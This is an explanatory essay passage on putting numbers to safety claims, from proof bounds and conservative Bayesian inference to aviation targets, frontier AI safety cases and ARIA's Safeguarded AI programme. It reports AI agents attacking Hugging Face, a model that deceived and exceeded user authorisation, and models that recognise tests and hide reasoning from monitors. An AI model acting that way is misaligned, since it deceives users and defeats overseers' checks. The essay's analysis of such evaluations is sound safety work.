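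Confidence levels can be combined. If one test limits how often the camera overlooks people and another limits how often the brakes fail, each with 97.5% confidence, then both limits hold with at least 95% confidence. The engineers can put these limits into the world model and compute a bound on the collision risk. Their claim then consists of the bound, its confidence level, and the condition that the world model is right. A guarantee that holds only in the limit adds nothing to this claim until somebody supplies a convergence rate, so the engineers have to count the risk of any component that relies on it as 1.

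### Doubt about the argument

The condition that the argument is right can matter more than the bound. Let X be the failure and A the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Ord and colleagues start from

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A proof supplies only P(X | A), the probability of failure if the argument is sound. Since no probability exceeds 1, it follows that

P(X) ≤ P(X | A) + P(not A)

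If a proof bounds the probability of failure at 10⁻⁹, but the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the proof supports a bound of only about 10⁻³. Tightening the proven bound to 10⁻¹² would make practically no difference.

This is the worst case, in which a flawed argument means certain failure. Ord and colleagues also consider a case in which a flaw leads to failure only one time in a thousand. The total is then just over one in a million, still a thousand times the figure in the proof. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a number is far larger than the number itself.

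Nobody can measure P(not A) directly, but records of past errors give a rough idea of its size. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even though mistakes can kill patients, hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

The paper divides possible flaws into errors in the theory, in the model and in the calculations. A proof checker mainly reduces calculation errors. If the checker is wrong once in a million cases but the world model has a 1% chance of being inadequate, a better checker hardly changes the total chance of a flaw.

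When an argument puts a risk at 10⁻⁹, doubt about the argument should raise the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. If the figure were 30%, the true risk could just as well be lower. Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, in answer to the objection that doubt never disappears and so no argument could ever be good enough. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But independence is as hard to get here as it is for monitors. A proof and a simulation that use the same world model share its mistakes, and the false Collatz proof got past two separately written checkers.

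A looser bound that holds even if an assumption is wrong can also reduce the risk added by doubt about that assumption. For the delivery robot, a one in a thousand doubt raises the worst-case risk from 0.0012 to 0.0022, which exceeds the limit of 0.002. But the engineers know the risk is at most 0.1, whatever the probability of a collision from Near. If their only doubt concerns that probability, the total is at most 0.0012 + 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0013.

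### Conservative Bayesian inference

Real trips can reduce the doubt as well. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues developed in work on software reliability from 2011, combines a proof with test results. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate, which assessors can seldom justify. The conservative version asks for much less:

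1. The assessor states how likely it is that the proved bound holds in reality, say 90% for the robot's 0.0012.
2. The assessor assumes nothing about the risk in the other 10% of cases.
3. After *n* real trips without a collision, the method considers every prior that fits the first step and reports the highest resulting probability of a collision on the next trip.

Before any trips, this probability is about 0.10. After at least a few dozen safe trips, it is roughly

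0.0012 + 0.04/n

If the bound is wrong, the most damaging possibility is a true risk about 1/n above it, where n is the number of trials in the test. A much higher risk would probably have caused a collision during the test, and a risk only slightly above the bound would add little to the combined figure.

About 50 safe trips are then enough for the limit of 0.002, compared with 1,497 for the ordinary 95% bound. If the assessor gives the proof only a 50% chance of applying, the number rises to about 350. The method could help even more with very strict targets. If a proof that rules out any failure has a 99.9% chance of being right, about 370,000 hours without a failure would support a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, whereas testing alone takes three billion hours.

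The method produces one number by averaging over what the assessor doesn't know. After the 50 trips, there could still be a 4% chance that the robot's true risk is around 2% per trip, ten times the limit. Someone buying a single robot may care more about that chance than about the average. The result also depends heavily on the 90% or 99.9%, which is somebody's judgement. The trips have to be real and representative, because simulated ones would repeat any error in the world model. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues applied the method to road tests of self-driving cars in 2019.

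### Targets in aviation and industry

A figure for the risk is useful only if somebody has decided how much risk is acceptable. American and European aviation authorities require each failure that could destroy a large aircraft to have a probability of around 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The number comes from a union bound. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators therefore aimed for at most 10⁻⁷ serious accidents per flight hour from all such faults together. They assumed an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic faults and gave each an equal share of that total.

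IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for industrial control systems, defines four safety integrity levels. The company responsible for a plant or machine uses a hazard analysis to select a level for each safety function before engineers design it. The table gives the limits for functions in continuous or frequent use, and the length of test that a 95% bound would require.

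| Target | Dangerous failures per hour | Hours without failure for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety integrity level 1 | Below 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Safety integrity level 2 | Below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million |
| Safety integrity level 3 | Below 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Safety integrity level 4 | Below 10⁻⁸ | 300 million |
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | About 10⁻⁹ or less | 3 billion |

If the delivery robot's trips last five minutes, its bound of 0.0012 per trip allows 0.014 collisions per hour, more than a thousand times the limit for level 1. Not every collision is dangerous, so the comparison is rough.

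The standards prescribe how engineers develop and check software, with stricter rules for more critical functions, instead of having them measure its failure rate against these targets. Levy and Perl write that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the aviation standard, DO-178. The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, don't contradict this. A faulty sensor led the flight control software to push the nose down repeatedly, as its specification required. The error was in the specification, so checking the code against it would not have revealed the problem.

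### A proposal to let regulators set the number

Levy and Perl want public authorities to set targets for AI too. They note that the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risk and document robustness, but doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. Under their proposal, the authority would publish the permitted failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs before any testing. They compare δ to a speed limit, which also implies that society tolerates some accidents.

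The authority could then divide δ among different causes of failure, much as aviation regulators did. In the proposal's example, an automatic braking system has to cope with glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise. Each cause *i* gets a limit δᵢ and a weight ωᵢ for how often it is present, and the budget is

ω₁δ₁ + ω₂δ₂ + ω₃δ₃ ≤ δ

For example, let δ be 10⁻⁹. Noise is always present and gets a limit of 0.5 × 10⁻⁹. If glare is present 5% of the time, it can have a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁹, and scratches, at 1%, can have 25 × 10⁻⁹. The weighted sum is 10⁻⁹.

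The example mixes units, because Levy and Perl set δ per hour of operation but their test estimates how often the network misclassifies an image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If a single misclassified image could cause a crash, the limit would have to be about 10⁻¹⁴ per image. The car might recover at the next image, but to rely on that, a regulator would need a model of how errors in successive images are related.

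Setting δ publicly would still be an improvement, because it would separate deciding how much risk people should accept from estimating how much risk there is. Developers now often make both judgments themselves.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

The practice of writing safety cases, such as the one based on debate, comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable AI models adopt it too. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 treats quantitative guarantees for these models as a research goal, not something current methods provide.

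OpenAI's rules have so far described acceptable risk in words. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* permits the release of a model with dangerous capabilities once the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders decide.

In September 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expresses doubt that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

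According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover containment, live monitoring and tamper-proof records for training, but not for the use of finished models. The blogger thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that they also call for approval by senior leaders and a record of dissenting views. Both summaries are fairly detailed, but neither mentions a permitted probability of failure. The closest thing to one is a recommendation to set blocking thresholds for how often models recognise that they are being tested. thezvi doubts that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

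OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety cases as a process already in use. The company relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to the public. This is sensible engineering, but nobody can calculate a figure for the whole system without knowing how often the layers fail together.

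Outside assessors started work at OpenAI in the same month. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

- Training didn't reward such behaviour.
- Strong tests don't bring it out.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

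If each of the four claims had a 95% chance of being true, the union bound would guarantee only an 80% chance that all four are true, which is low for a safety case. The claims also share a weakness. If a model recognises tests and conceals its reasoning, the fourth claim is false and the evidence for the third could be misleading. The second may still be true, but only because the model behaves well whenever it is tested.

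Some of the evidence can't supply a failure rate. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a report on a later OpenAI article, explains that audits in which AI agents search for bad behaviour don't show how often it occurs in real use. The article recommends combining such audits with fixed tests and observing deployed models.

Decisions can still be cautious without a figure. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to exceed what users had authorised. Comparing it with the previous model was enough for that decision, but wouldn't show that the previous model was safe. In December OpenAI proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the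 company suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The article mentions no corresponding measure of whether safeguards are sufficient.

### The change of course at ARIA

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to produce such figures with its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple's 2024 plan was to build "gatekeepers" that would let an AI system act only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. He hoped that demonstrating them in commercially valuable and safety-critical uses would build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

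In November 2025 Dalrymple abandoned part of the plan, when the programme was about to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper method. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought he would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to tools for writing and checking specifications, models and proofs. He suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a first demonstration.

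A second reason for the change, according to Nora Ammann's May 2026 thesis, is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Ammann now wants to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. This aim is more achievable, as Claude's proofs for software libraries suggest. Verified software can close the gaps through which an AI agent might break into a power grid, but it doesn't provide a figure for the risk that the agent will try.

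Some of the original goals remain. The tools should be able to express a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and to combine guarantees about parts into guarantees about larger systems. Ammann also wants regulators to be able to accept a company's proof, which requires good evidence that the proof applies to the system in use. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and she hasn't decided whether progress will justify another round of funding for applications that year.
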